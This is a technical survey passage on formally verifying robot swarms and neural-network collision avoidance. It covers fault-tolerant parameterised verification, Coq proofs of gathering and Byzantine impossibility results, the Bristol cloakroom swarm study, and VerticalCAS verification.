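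The method gives a more useful limit when extra agents eventually stop making a difference. In another example, any number of transmitters try to send messages over four channels while any number of jammers interfere. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one. Once every channel is jammed, more jammers can do no further harm, so the probability of failing to deliver six messages in 25 rounds is at most 0.1935 however many jammers there are. This is the chance of five or fewer successes in 25 attempts that each succeed with probability 0.3.

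### Swarms with broken members

These results assume that every robot follows its program, which is unlikely in a large swarm. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* reports Winfield and Nembrini's finding that, in a swarm running the alpha algorithm, a partial failure was worse than a total one. A robot whose wheels had stopped but whose radio still worked held the whole swarm in place, because the others kept treating it as a neighbour.

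Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), dealt with this by adding a second type of agent. It can do everything a healthy agent does, but its variables may also get stuck, flip or drift up and down. They then ask whether a property holds in swarms of every size as long as the share of faulty agents stays below a given limit. A designer can require the property to hold despite the faults, or only require that it eventually holds again after any fault, which is called recovery. They used the method to look for the share of faulty robots that the alpha algorithm can tolerate.

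In *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano automated the search for the largest tolerable share of faulty robots. In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2020), Lomuscio and Pirovano gave each fault a probability and applied the method to foraging. They have also extended parameterised verification to strategic properties, which concern what some agents can achieve whatever the others do.

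In all this work on faults, the designer lists the possible faults beforehand. A stuck wheel is easy to include, but the guarantee doesn't cover failures nobody thought of.

### When more robots spoil the result

An emergence threshold requires the property to hold for every larger swarm. Many real swarms work only within a range of sizes. Foraging robots get in each other's way, and larger swarms running the alpha algorithm split more often. A swarm that works well with 20 to 200 robots but jams at 201 has no emergence threshold, even though it would work well for someone deploying 50. That person needs both a lower and an upper limit, but the definition provides only the lower one.

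The models behind the beta and ant coverage results let any number of robots share a cell, so they ignore crowding and cannot be used to show that robots never collide. Limiting the number of robots per cell would undermine the proof for the beta algorithm, because an extra robot could no longer shadow another from the same cell. It would also change what the result means. With one robot per cell, a 5 × 5 arena would be nearly two-thirds full at 16 robots and completely full at 25, so "every swarm of 16 or more" would cover only ten sizes, which a checker could in principle check individually.

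A more realistic model would let the arena grow with the swarm, but then the number of positions would also be unlimited. This is the case on the rings that Sangnier and colleagues studied, where safety is undecidable unless the robots move synchronously or follow a restricted kind of algorithm.

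## Robots that must meet at one point: machine-checked proofs and faulty members

The methods that cover every swarm size have so far put the robots on a grid or ring, or ignored their positions. A mathematical proof can also cover swarms of any size whose robots may stand anywhere in a room. Since the early 2010s, a group of mostly French researchers has written such proofs in a form that a computer can check. Much of their work concerns gathering, in which all the robots must meet at one point that nobody has chosen in advance, and stay there.

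### Looking, computing and moving

Ichiro Suzuki and Masafumi Yamashita introduced the standard model in 1999. Its robots are points that all follow the same program. They have no names, no memory and no way to send messages, and they share no compass, unit of length or sense of left and right. Each robot repeats a cycle of three phases.

1. **Look:** it records where all the robots are, in its own coordinates.
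2. **Compute:** its program calculates a destination from this snapshot alone.
3. **Move:** it goes there.

Results depend heavily on timing. Under full synchrony, all the robots go through each cycle together. Under semi-synchrony, some robots go through a whole cycle together while the others wait, and every robot gets infinitely many turns. Under asynchrony, there may be any finite delay between a robot's looking and moving, so it may act on an outdated snapshot.

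An algorithm has to work for every schedule that the timing model allows. Researchers describe this as a game against an adversary who tries to make the algorithm fail by choosing the schedule and each robot's unit of length.

### Why two robots may never meet

Suppose two robots stand apart. Each robot is at position 0 in its own coordinates, and the adversary can choose the units so that the other is always at 1. Both robots therefore have the same snapshot, and because the program is deterministic, it always gives them the same destination, d, in those coordinates.

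- If d is 1, each robot heads for the other's position. The adversary activates both at once, and they swap places.
- If d is anything else, the adversary activates only one robot. It stops somewhere other than its partner's position, so the two are still apart. The adversary then changes the units so that the remaining distance is 1 again, and activates the other robot.

In both cases the next round starts from an equivalent situation, so the robots never meet, as Suzuki and Yamashita showed. *Impossibility of Gathering, a Certification* (Courtieu, Rieg and colleagues, 2014) gives a machine-checked proof and extends the result to any even number of robots on a line. The robots start in two equal piles, and a pile whose members always move together behaves like a single robot. The result holds even if no robot may take two turns between consecutive turns of another.

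Two robots that always move at the same time can meet at the midpoint, and if they strictly take turns, the first can go to the second. Semi-synchrony allows both patterns, and no single rule works for both.

The midpoint rule still brings the robots closer under semi-synchrony, because each move at least halves the distance between them. Robots that start ten metres apart are within a centimetre of each other after ten moves, and real robots would have collided by then. This weaker goal, called convergence, requires that for any distance ε, however small, the robots eventually stay within ε of one point.

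### Proofs that a computer checks

The argument about two robots covers every possible program. A model checker examines one particular system, so it is unsuited to proving such a statement. In a proof assistant, a user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof, and the software checks every step of the proof. Pactole, the project behind these results, uses the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq).

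Coq treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. It checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't supply text where it needs a number. A small part of Coq, the kernel, does this check and rejects any proof with an invalid step, whether a person or another program wrote it.

*Certified Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant Mobile Robots* (Auger, Bouzid and colleagues, 2013) explains how Pactole states theorems about all robot programs at once. Pactole defines a program as any function from snapshots to destinations whose result stays the same when two robots in the snapshot are exchanged, because robots have no names. A theorem about every such function therefore needs no robot code. The whole development for the two-pile result took about 480 lines of definitions and 430 lines of proof.

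The drawback of Pactole is the labour it requires. *Using Model Checking to Formally Verify Rendezvous Algorithms for Robots with Lights* (2019) notes that it lacks automation, so users must write the proofs themselves and know both Coq and the mathematics involved.

### A certified algorithm for three or more robots

With three or more robots, gathering is possible from any starting arrangement except one where the robots are split equally between two points. *Certified Universal Gathering in R² for Oblivious Mobile Robots* (Courtieu, Rieg and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for robots in a plane and proves it correct in Coq for any number of robots from three upwards. The algorithm works under semi-synchronous timing, and the robots must be able to count how many robots are at each point.

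1. If one spot holds more robots than any other, go there.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest circle that encloses all the robots and choose a target. This is normally the circle's centre. If the robots on the circle occupy exactly three spots that form a triangle with unequal sides, the target is the corner opposite the longest side, or opposite the base if two sides are equal.
3. If some robots are neither on the circle nor at the target, only those robots move to the target. Once there are none left, every active robot moves there.

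The proof has three main steps. The first shows that all robots that move in the same round go to the same place. The robots use different coordinate systems, but rotating or rescaling a picture doesn't change which side of a triangle is longest or where the circle's centre lies. Proofs on paper usually skip this step, but Coq requires it.

Second, the robots never form two equal piles. Suppose a round ended with half the robots at X and half at Y, and that those that moved went to X. Then Y already held at least half of them before the round. Either the robots were already in two equal piles, which the theorem excludes, or Y was the largest pile, and the first rule would have sent the robots to Y, not X.

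Third, the process ends. Courtieu and colleagues gave each arrangement two whole numbers, one for the stage the algorithm has reached and one for how many robots still have to move in that stage. Every round in which a robot moves lowers the first number, or leaves it unchanged and lowers the second. The numbers can't keep falling this way forever, and some robot eventually moves as long as the robots are not all together, so they must eventually meet.

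The file with the algorithm and its proof has 478 lines of definitions and intermediate statements and 2,836 lines of proof. Coq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, meaning every statement assumed without proof. Of the 39 axioms here, 26 describe the real numbers, two state that there are at least three robots, and eleven concern circles and triangles.

One of the eleven axioms, as printed, leads to a contradiction. It states that the smallest circle around a list of points is unique, but it doesn't exclude the empty list, which every circle of radius zero encloses. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the certificate strictly proves nothing until the axiom is limited to non-empty lists. This repair should be easy, because the theorem never concerns an empty group. The kernel could not have caught the error, because it checks the steps of a proof, not the axioms.

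The formal statement is still more reliable than the text around it. In the introduction to their case study, Courtieu and colleagues write that the impossibility for two robots also holds under full synchrony, but the midpoint rule disproves this. The theorem they had checked in 2014 does not include that claim. They also remark that many errors in published papers come from a mismatch between a paper's stated model and the one its proof uses.

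The 2016 theorem is also restricted to semi-synchronous robots, so it doesn't cover robots that act on outdated snapshots. Balabonski and colleagues later extended Pactole to asynchronous robots. According to *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025), they also proved that a model with continuous movement and one with discrete steps can each simulate every run of the other. There was no such proof for the alpha algorithm's grid.

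### When some of the robots are faulty

A Byzantine agent is a faulty or hostile member that may behave in any way, so a result that allows for Byzantine robots doesn't depend on a list of expected faults. In Pactole, the adversary places these robots wherever it likes in each round, and the correct robots can't tell which robots are Byzantine.

Auger and colleagues gave machine-checked proofs of two limits, which Bouzid and others had earlier proved on paper. The correct robots cannot be guaranteed to converge if

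- at least half of all the robots are Byzantine, under full synchrony, or
- at least a third are Byzantine, under semi-synchrony.

For n robots, f of them Byzantine, these conditions are n ≤ 2f and n ≤ 3f. The robots move along a line, can all see each other and can count the robots at each spot. Weaker sensors or a more hostile schedule would only make their task harder, so the limits would still apply.

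An example with ten robots, five of them Byzantine, shows why convergence cannot be guaranteed when half the robots are faulty. Suppose the five correct robots are together at A and the five Byzantine ones are together at B. If the program makes the correct robots move, the adversary can move the Byzantine ones so that the correct robots see the same arrangement as before. The correct robots then move by the same amount again, and this repeats forever. Any program that converges must therefore keep a robot still when it sees five robots at its own position, including itself, and five at another.

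Now the adversary mixes the piles, with two correct and three Byzantine robots at A, and three correct and two Byzantine robots at B. Every correct robot is again in one pile of five and sees another opposite, so it stays where it is and the two groups of correct robots never get closer. If there are more Byzantine robots than correct ones, the extras can stand halfway between the piles and the argument still holds.

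Under semi-synchrony, three Byzantine robots out of nine are enough to prevent gathering. A robot in a pile of six that faces a pile of three must stay still, because the six may be all the correct robots, already gathered. The adversary puts three correct robots at A and three at B. The Byzantine robots join those at A, and the adversary activates only A, where the correct robots stay because they are in a pile of six. The Byzantine robots then move to B, and the adversary activates only B, with the same result. By repeating this, the adversary keeps giving every correct robot turns, but none ever moves. Full synchrony prevents this because it activates A and B together, so the Byzantine robots would have to be in both places at once.

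In a semi-synchronous group of three robots, a single Byzantine robot can prevent convergence, and therefore gathering. The theorems don't show that any program succeeds with fewer Byzantine robots than the limit.

### Errors in published algorithms

Most robot algorithms come with a proof on paper, and model checkers have found mistakes in several of them. In 2010, Blin, Milani, Potop-Butucaru and Tixeuil published an algorithm with which three robots patrol a ring forever without two of them occupying the same node. The ring must have at least ten nodes, and the number of nodes must not be a multiple of three. Bérard, Lafourcade and colleagues, including Potop-Butucaru and Tixeuil, checked the algorithm on a ten-node ring in *Formal verification of mobile robot protocols* (2016).

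| Timing | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full synchrony | 256,315 | No collision |
| Semi-synchrony | 407,175 | No collision |
| Asynchrony | 3,429,715 | Collision |

The counterexample starts with three robots side by side. The two outer robots both decide to move outwards, but only one does so straight away. That robot then looks again and decides to move further out, while the other makes its delayed move. From then on, some robot always has a pending move based on an outdated snapshot, until two robots head for the same node.

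Bérard and colleagues changed one rule. After the first outward move, two robots are still side by side and the third stands one empty node away. Under the old rule, the third robot then moved further away, whereas under the new rule the outer robot of the pair moves away instead. If that robot has already decided to make this move, its outdated decision is still correct. They checked the repaired algorithm on rings of 10, 11, 13, 14 and 16 nodes and then proved it for every permitted size by induction, again on paper.

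*Model Checking of Robot Gathering* (Doan, Bonnet and Ogata, 2018) reports counterexamples to a published algorithm for asynchronous gathering on a ring and traces them to design errors. Sangnier and colleagues examined a version of the patrol algorithm for larger groups, in which the ring has five more nodes than there are robots. They found previously unknown collisions for 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12 robots, even under full synchrony. The 2023 slides *Safety and Versatility* state that researchers were still finding incorrect algorithms.

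The undecidability mentioned earlier prevents full automation. Sangnier and colleagues' proof for asynchronous robots uses exactly 42 robots on a ring of variable size. The robots imitate a simple computer, storing numbers as distances along the ring. At the start, one robot decides to step onto a particular empty node but delays the move. If the calculation ever finishes, another robot decides to step onto the same node, and the two collide. The rest of the argument is the same as for the row of agents that imitates a Turing machine.

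Without delayed moves, checking for collisions is easy. These robots may start in any collision-free arrangement, so the arrangement just before a first collision is also a permitted start. It is therefore enough to check whether any single step from a permitted start causes a collision, and a solver can do this for all ring sizes at once. This method works only for safety, and whether the robots reach a given goal is undecidable under all three kinds of timing.

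### What an impossibility theorem tells a designer

A search that finds no fault shows only that one algorithm worked in the cases examined. If the search finds a fault, the designer still doesn't know whether a better algorithm exists, and may spend years looking for one. An impossibility theorem rules out every algorithm that meets its assumptions.

Model checking can establish an impossibility result when a problem is small enough to have only finitely many possible programs, so Courtieu and colleagues went slightly too far when they wrote in 2014 that no method exists for deriving such results by model checking. Auger and colleagues report that Devismes and others used a model checker to search all possible programs for three robots on a 3 × 3 grid and found none that explored the whole grid. That result applies only to three robots on a grid of that size.

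Impossibility results also carry over to harder settings, whereas a proof that an algorithm works carries over only to easier ones. Every semi-synchronous run is also a possible asynchronous run, so two asynchronous robots can't be guaranteed to meet either. *Hardwired Pattern Formation by Mobile Robots with Common Unit Distance* (2026) makes this inference, then uses a separate argument to show that two asynchronous robots can't reliably stop at a chosen distance from each other if that distance is longer than the minimum a robot is sure to cover in one move.

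"Impossible" here means that every program fails under at least one schedule; the proof does not establish how often such a schedule occurs. It does show which assumptions a designer could change. The two robots swap places only if they can move at the same moment, so strict turn-taking prevents the swap. Navarra and Piselli (2025), in *Oblivious Robots Under Round Robin*, study gathering on graphs under that kind of schedule.

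The proof also assumes that a robot always chooses the same destination from the same snapshot. If each active robot instead tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or go to the other's position, the pair has an even chance of meeting in every round, whether the adversary activates one robot or both. After ten rounds, the chance that they are still apart is less than one in a thousand.

If four robots out of ten may be Byzantine, no improvement to the program will guarantee convergence under semi-synchrony. The theorem stops applying if the designer enforces full synchrony, adds at least three more correct robots, or gives the robots a capability the model leaves out, such as memory.

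## A swarm of cloakroom robots: checking the model against real robots

Impossibility theorems, thresholds and calculated probabilities all describe models, so someone still has to check whether physical robots behave as the models assume. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a probabilistic model, two simulators and a swarm of real robots at the University of Bristol.

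The swarm is meant to run a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. The study covers a small part of this job, with five robots and three carriers (platforms that hold people's belongings) in an arena 3.7 metres square. A robot wanders at random until it finds a carrier, then drives underneath and lifts it. It wanders again until it reaches a deposit zone along the right-hand wall. A fire exit in the opposite corner has a red zone in front of it and a 50-centimetre-wide amber buffer zone around the red zone.

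### From requirements to properties

The requirements build on Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, a process for assuring the safety of swarms.

- No robot ever enters the red zone.
- There is never more than one robot in the amber zone.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the deposit zone at any time. A robot counts as stationary if it hasn't moved for over ten seconds.

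All three are safety properties. The third is stricter than it looks. Each robot is 20% of a swarm of five, so no robot may stop for long.

The first requirement becomes `A [G ¬red]`, where A means "on every run". The checker can also calculate `P=? [F≤T red]`, the probability that a robot enters the red zone within T time steps. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote about 55 such properties and gathered their evidence in five steps.

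1. **Simple simulation.** They ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each in a simulator that assumes robots recognise objects perfectly and removes carriers once delivered.
2. **Detailed simulation.** They ran ten trials of the same length in a simulator with friction, collisions and sensor noise. It uses the same code as the real robots.
3. **Building the model.** Each robot is searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding a collision during one of these activities, which makes six modes. They averaged the trials and took a reading for every second. Each reading gives the share of robots in each mode, rounded to one of five levels, and whether any robot is in the red or amber zone.
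4. **Model checking.** They checked the properties with PRISM.
5. **Physical trials.** They ran five trials with real robots and tracked them with external cameras, so that faults in the robots' own sensors couldn't distort the evidence.

### Where the evidence agreed

The table gives the average time per 200-second trial. The figure for the simple simulator comes from the model built on its data.

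| Situation | Simple simulation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot is in the red zone | 14 s | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot is in the amber zone | – | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot is in the amber zone | – | 31 s | 80 s |

All three kinds of evidence show that the swarm violates the fire-exit requirement. For the simple simulation, PRISM returned a counterexample that reaches the red zone at time step 11. The violation is unsurprising, since the robots wander at random and their program has no rule for avoiding the exit.

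Each simulation had an error that made the swarm look safer than it is. The real robots spent five times as long in the red zone as the simple simulation predicted, and several robots were in the amber zone at once for four times as long as the detailed simulation predicted.

The model checker seems to have added little to the simulations here. For the detailed simulation, PRISM counted 46 states that lead to the red zone in the next step, and gave an average probability of 0.23 over all states. These numbers fit a model with 200 states, one per second, in which each of the 46 always leads to the red zone. The ten simulated trials also averaged 46 seconds in the red zone. The model therefore appears to be a single averaged timeline, so searching it exhaustively can't find a rare failure that the simulations missed.

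Averaging also hides information that a designer needs. An average of 14 seconds could mean that a robot blocks the exit briefly in every trial, or that one blocks it for the entire trial in 7% of trials and never in the others.

### What the team did about the disagreement

Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to how each version implements wandering, collision avoidance and positioning, and to small inaccuracies that build up during a trial. They suggest that averaging over many more trials might narrow the gap, but physical trials are too expensive. However, more trials would only remove differences due to chance, and the gap will remain if the simulator is consistently wrong. Averages from ten simulated and five physical trials aren't enough to tell whether the gap is due to chance or to a consistent error in the simulator.

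The physical measurements are also flawed, because the cameras lost robots that were underneath carriers, once for almost 23 seconds, and positions were available only 79% to 90% of the time. The team used the nearest available reading for each second, so a hidden robot could be counted as inside the red zone after it had left, or outside it after it had entered.

The work led to one design change. The verification engineers pointed out that the simple simulator had no separate mode for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one. The other changes are proposals. A Bluetooth beacon could mark the fire exit so that robots avoid it. Random time limits could stop robots from endlessly dodging each other, since the simple simulation showed them avoiding collisions more often than working. Nobody corrected the simulators to match the real robots, and the physical trials covered only the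 fire-exit requirement.

The different kinds of evidence could easily agree because the fault was so common. If all five physical trials had been clean, they would have ruled out only failure rates above 45% per trial, with 95% confidence. Combining evidence in these amounts is a good way to confirm a frequent fault, but it only weakly supports a claim that the swarm is safe.

### How a wrong probability changes the verdict

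A model checker calculates from the probabilities it receives, so any error in them passes straight into the verdict. Suppose a swarm has a small chance, f, of failing at each step, and the requirement is that the chance of any failure within 1,000 steps is at most 5%. If the steps are independent, that chance is

1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰

| | Failure rate per step | Chance of failure within 1,000 steps | Requirement met? |
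|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate used in the model | 0.00004 | 3.9% | Yes |
| True rate | 0.00008 | 7.7% | No |

The calculation is correct in both rows, but the first answer is wrong for the real swarm because it uses half the true failure rate. Testing could easily produce this error. Four failures in 100,000 test steps would give the estimate in the table. The true rate would produce eight on average, but about one test in ten of that length would still have four or fewer.

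Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues therefore carry the uncertainty through the calculation in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (2016). In the example, four failures in 100,000 steps give a 95% confidence interval for f of about 0.000011 to 0.000102. The chance of failure within 1,000 steps is then between 1.1% and 9.7%. This range includes the 5% limit, so the engineer needs more data before giving a verdict.

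Often nobody has measured the individual probabilities. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot. Its operators may not know how often the arm fails to pick a fruit, but they may know from 200 past missions that 80% succeeded and that a mission takes 4.75 seconds on average. The method infers the model's probabilities from such observations, then uses them to predict something unmeasured, such as energy use. But different combinations of probabilities can fit the same observations, and they may give different predictions for energy use.

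Better estimates don't help if the model leaves out part of the system. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the real robots had a protective layer that prevented collisions, but the simulation did not include it. In some tasks, this layer changed the group's behaviour by making robots slow down, turn away or stop further apart than in simulation. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025), real robots mostly reproduced the predicted behaviours, but milling, a collective circling motion, was stable over a narrower range of settings than predicted.

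Engineers can reduce such surprises by starting with the hardware. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes a process in which they measure the real robots, put the measurements into the simulator, run experiments there and then test on real robots, making corrections along the way.

### Building the robots to match the model

*Property-driven design for swarm robotics* (Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues, 2012) works in the opposite direction. The designer writes down the required properties, then improves a model until a model checker confirms that it satisfies them. The designer then builds a simulated swarm, and finally a real one, to match the model. If either swarm behaves differently from the model, the designer corrects the model and checks the properties again.

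The example task is aggregation, in which robots in a twelve-sided arena have to gather on one of two black spots, either of which is big enough for all of them. The first property is that they all reach the same spot within 1,000 seconds. The second is that, once they have all gathered, they stay together for at least ten seconds with a probability of at least 0.67.

The model counts how many robots are on each spot and how many are elsewhere. It ignores their positions, so the chance that a wandering robot enters a spot at any step is that spot's share of the floor area. In the first design, robots left a spot with a fixed probability. Brambilla and colleagues used PRISM to find that this worked poorly even with the best setting, and rejected the design before building anything. In the second design, a robot is less likely to leave when it senses more robots nearby.

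| Robots | First design, model | Second design, model | Second design, simulation | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100 of 100 runs | – |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 53 of 100 runs | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.000088 | 0.25 | 2 of 100 runs | 0.01 |

*Probability of gathering on one spot within 1,000 seconds, or number of successful runs.*

The model was much too optimistic for larger swarms. Brambilla and colleagues explain that robots spend time avoiding each other, and those already on a spot block the way for others. They therefore lowered the chance of entering a spot in the model. For 20 robots, reducing it by about a quarter, from 0.0625 to 0.0475, cut the predicted success rate from 0.79 to 0.53.

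They chose the new values to match the simulation, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the corrected model. Interference may not be the whole explanation. The floor areas printed for the 20-robot arena give a chance of 0.04, not 0.0625. If the areas are right, the original input was too high even without interference.

The printed formula for leaving a spot also contradicts its description, because it makes a robot more likely to leave when it has more neighbours. The formula most likely gives the probability of staying. If so, a robot that senses nine others in the 50-robot version would never leave. This would keep a complete group together, but it could leave the swarm permanently split between the two spots.

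Finally, ten real robots gathered in all ten runs, though slightly more slowly than in simulation. With 95% confidence, this result shows only that the true success rate is at least 74%. Brambilla and colleagues did not test 20 or 50 real robots, the swarm sizes at which the model had been wrong.

*Property-Driven Design for Robot Swarms* (Brambilla, Dorigo and Birattari, 2014) developed the method further and added a foraging example. The method's main advantage is that a designer can discard a bad idea with little work. The cloakroom method needs a working simulation before there is any model to check, but its model starts from recorded behaviour instead of estimates based on floor area. Both methods still require somebody to write the individual robot's program, and a property that holds in the model isn't guaranteed to hold in the program.

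### Putting the evidence into a safety case

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Existing robot standards deal with individual machines, so Abeywickrama and colleagues designed AERoS to cover emergent behaviour. It adapts a process for assuring machine-learning components and has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, design of the behaviour, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument, and the team returns to an earlier stage if it finds problems later.

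The proposed cloakroom requirements cover faults as well as normal operation. For example, high-impact collisions must increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a visitor. AERoS matches the method to the requirement. It uses simulation or physical tests for a faulty wheel, which is hard to model, and probabilistic model checking for the number of stationary robots. Engineers also log how they expect the deployed swarm to differ from the tests.

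This makes gaps in the evidence easier to spot but doesn't fill them. One requirement allows less than one high-impact collision in a day of faultless operation, but the five physical trials in the later study lasted less than 17 minutes in total. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet worked through the whole AERoS process for any swarm.

### Verification outside the laboratory

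Most swarm research has not reached outdoor testing, let alone verified deployment. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveys 330 recent conference papers on controlling, verifying or managing swarms. Only 8% included outdoor experiments, and 1% involved outdoor swarms of more than three aircraft.

Their own system flew eight small drones outdoors. It relies on runtime monitors, programs that check actions against rules while the system runs and can block or flag violations. Every half second, each drone calculates a box intended to contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it to the others. A drone brakes if it finds that another's box overlaps its own. The calculation starts from the drone's measured position and speed, so nobody has to model the whole swarm in advance.

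The researchers deliberately sent the drones towards the same point. The monitors detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. But only about 60% of the messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five consecutive messages gets through with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. This assumes that losses are independent, but a blocked or overloaded radio could lose several messages in a row. Most messages took about half a second to arrive, but the slowest took 2.8 seconds, which uses up most of the four-second warning. The tests are good evidence that the monitors work in practice, but they don't guarantee that the drones will never collide.

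Certification would require far stronger evidence. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, adopt a civil aviation target of fewer than one uncontrolled crash per ten million flight hours. Demonstrating this through test flights alone would take about 30 million hours without a crash, so they use a Markov chain instead. They conclude that their design could meet the target if a separate safety monitor on each drone catches more than 99.91% of critical faults. They calculate that a monitor that missed twice as many faults, 0.18%, would fall short. They have not yet built the hardware, verified the software or tested the design in flight.

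## Collision avoidance by neural networks: verifying learned controllers

In the cases so far, each robot followed a rule written by people, which a modeller could turn into a small state machine. A trained neural network has no hand-written rule to translate. Its behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights set during training, so a verifier has to treat the network as a mathematical function.

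Researchers have often tested such methods on VerticalCAS, a prototype that advises pilots once a second on whether to climb or descend. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that the system's neural networks approximate a table that scores each possible piece of advice in each situation. The system has nine networks, one for each piece of advice the pilot may have received a second earlier. Each network scores nine options, ranging from "clear of conflict" to climbing or descending at 2,500 feet per minute or more, and the system issues the highest-scoring one. The networks' scores differ slightly from the table's, which can change the advice, so a proof that the table is safe would not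 cover the networks.

### One unit as four inequalities

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) encodes a violation of the safety property as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can take any value and others only 0 or 1. If a solver finds values that satisfy all of them, those values form a counterexample, and if no such values exist, the property holds.

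Most of a network is linear, because each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The exception is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive total z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its output is x = max(0, z).

Suppose a unit has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and z = 3a − 2b. Then z lies between −2 and 3. The encoding adds a yes-or-no variable, δ, and four inequalities:

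- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ z
- x ≤ 3δ
- x ≤ z + 2(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth lines force x to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least zero. If δ is 0, the first and third lines force x to be zero, and the second requires z to be at most zero. The four lines therefore encode the ReLU exactly. To check whether the output can reach 2.5, the solver tries both values of δ. With δ = 0 the output is always zero, but with δ = 1 the inputs a = 1 and b = 0.25 give 2.5.

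The 3 and the 2 in these lines come from the bounds on z, and tighter bounds can make δ unnecessary. If a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.5, z is never below 0.5, so the unit is always on and the single equation x = z replaces all four lines. Each unit that the bounds leave undecided gives the solver two cases, so n such units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers can usually rule out most of these without trying them.

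### Ten seconds of flight

To cover several seconds, the tool, VenMAS, makes a new copy of the variables for each second and links each copy to the next. One copy contains the aircraft's situation, the network's constraints, the choice of the highest score, the pilot's response and the equations of motion. If h is the other aircraft's height relative to the pilot's own, v the pilot's climb rate and a the acceleration, then one second later

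h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a

In this study only one aircraft has VerticalCAS, and the other flies level. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 units. The equipped aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other and is descending towards it. Its pilot can respond to each piece of advice with one of up to three accelerations, and the property must hold for all of them.

For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, VenMAS returned a counterexample in which the system advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute three times in a row. Each time, the pilot responds by accelerating upward at a quarter of gravity, or 8.05 feet per second squared. The equations give the following path.

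| Second | Height above the other aircraft (feet) | Climb rate (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129.0 | −22.5 |
| 1 | 110.5 | −14.45 |
| 2 | 100.1 | −6.4 |
| 3 | 97.7 | 1.65 |

The aircraft falls just over two feet short of the required 100-foot separation. If the pilot had followed the same advice with an acceleration of a third of gravity, the separation would never have fallen below 105 feet. Testing only with pilots who accelerate briskly would not have revealed the fault.

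The running time depends on the initial rate of descent as well as on the size of the network and the number of steps. For ten steps, the check took less than three seconds at initial descent rates of up to 37.5 feet per second, about 22 minutes at 39.5, and more than the one-hour limit at 43.5. Akintunde and colleagues think the hard cases lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states, where the bounds become looser.

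They also tried writing a separate program for each sequence of pilot responses. This took about 15 seconds for eight steps, 48 for nine and 170 for ten, roughly tripling with each step, as expected with three possible responses. It was usually slower than a single large program, but much faster on a different problem in which an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it.

A bounded-time result applies only to the time steps in the program. Each check tests whether the aircraft are far enough apart after exactly k seconds, so ten seconds require ten checks, which don't cover the eleventh second or the moments between steps. The model also replaces a continuous range of accelerations with three values, so it could miss a fault at a value in between.

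The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, so they still have 15 seconds left at the ten-step limit. The counterexample therefore shows them at a dangerous height difference but not in a near mid-air collision. Following the encounter to the point where they could collide would take about 25 steps.

### Two aircraft that both react

In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues gave each aircraft its own VerticalCAS. Neither VerticalCAS directs the other, so together they form a small decentralised system. The networks are larger, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units and about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants). At each step, each pilot chooses between two accelerations.

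The question is now whether the first pilot can choose accelerations that put the aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds, whatever the second pilot does. At the start, the first aircraft is descending at 5 feet per second and the second is climbing at the same rate. The table gives the time VenMAS needed with a single large program.

| Seconds ahead | Second aircraft 30 feet below | 10 feet above | 50 feet above | 90 feet above |
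|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 0.53 s | 4.17 s | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 303 s | 994 s | 0.67 s | 0.85 s |
| 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.20 s | 3.40 s |
| 5 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 9.63 s | 9.22 s |

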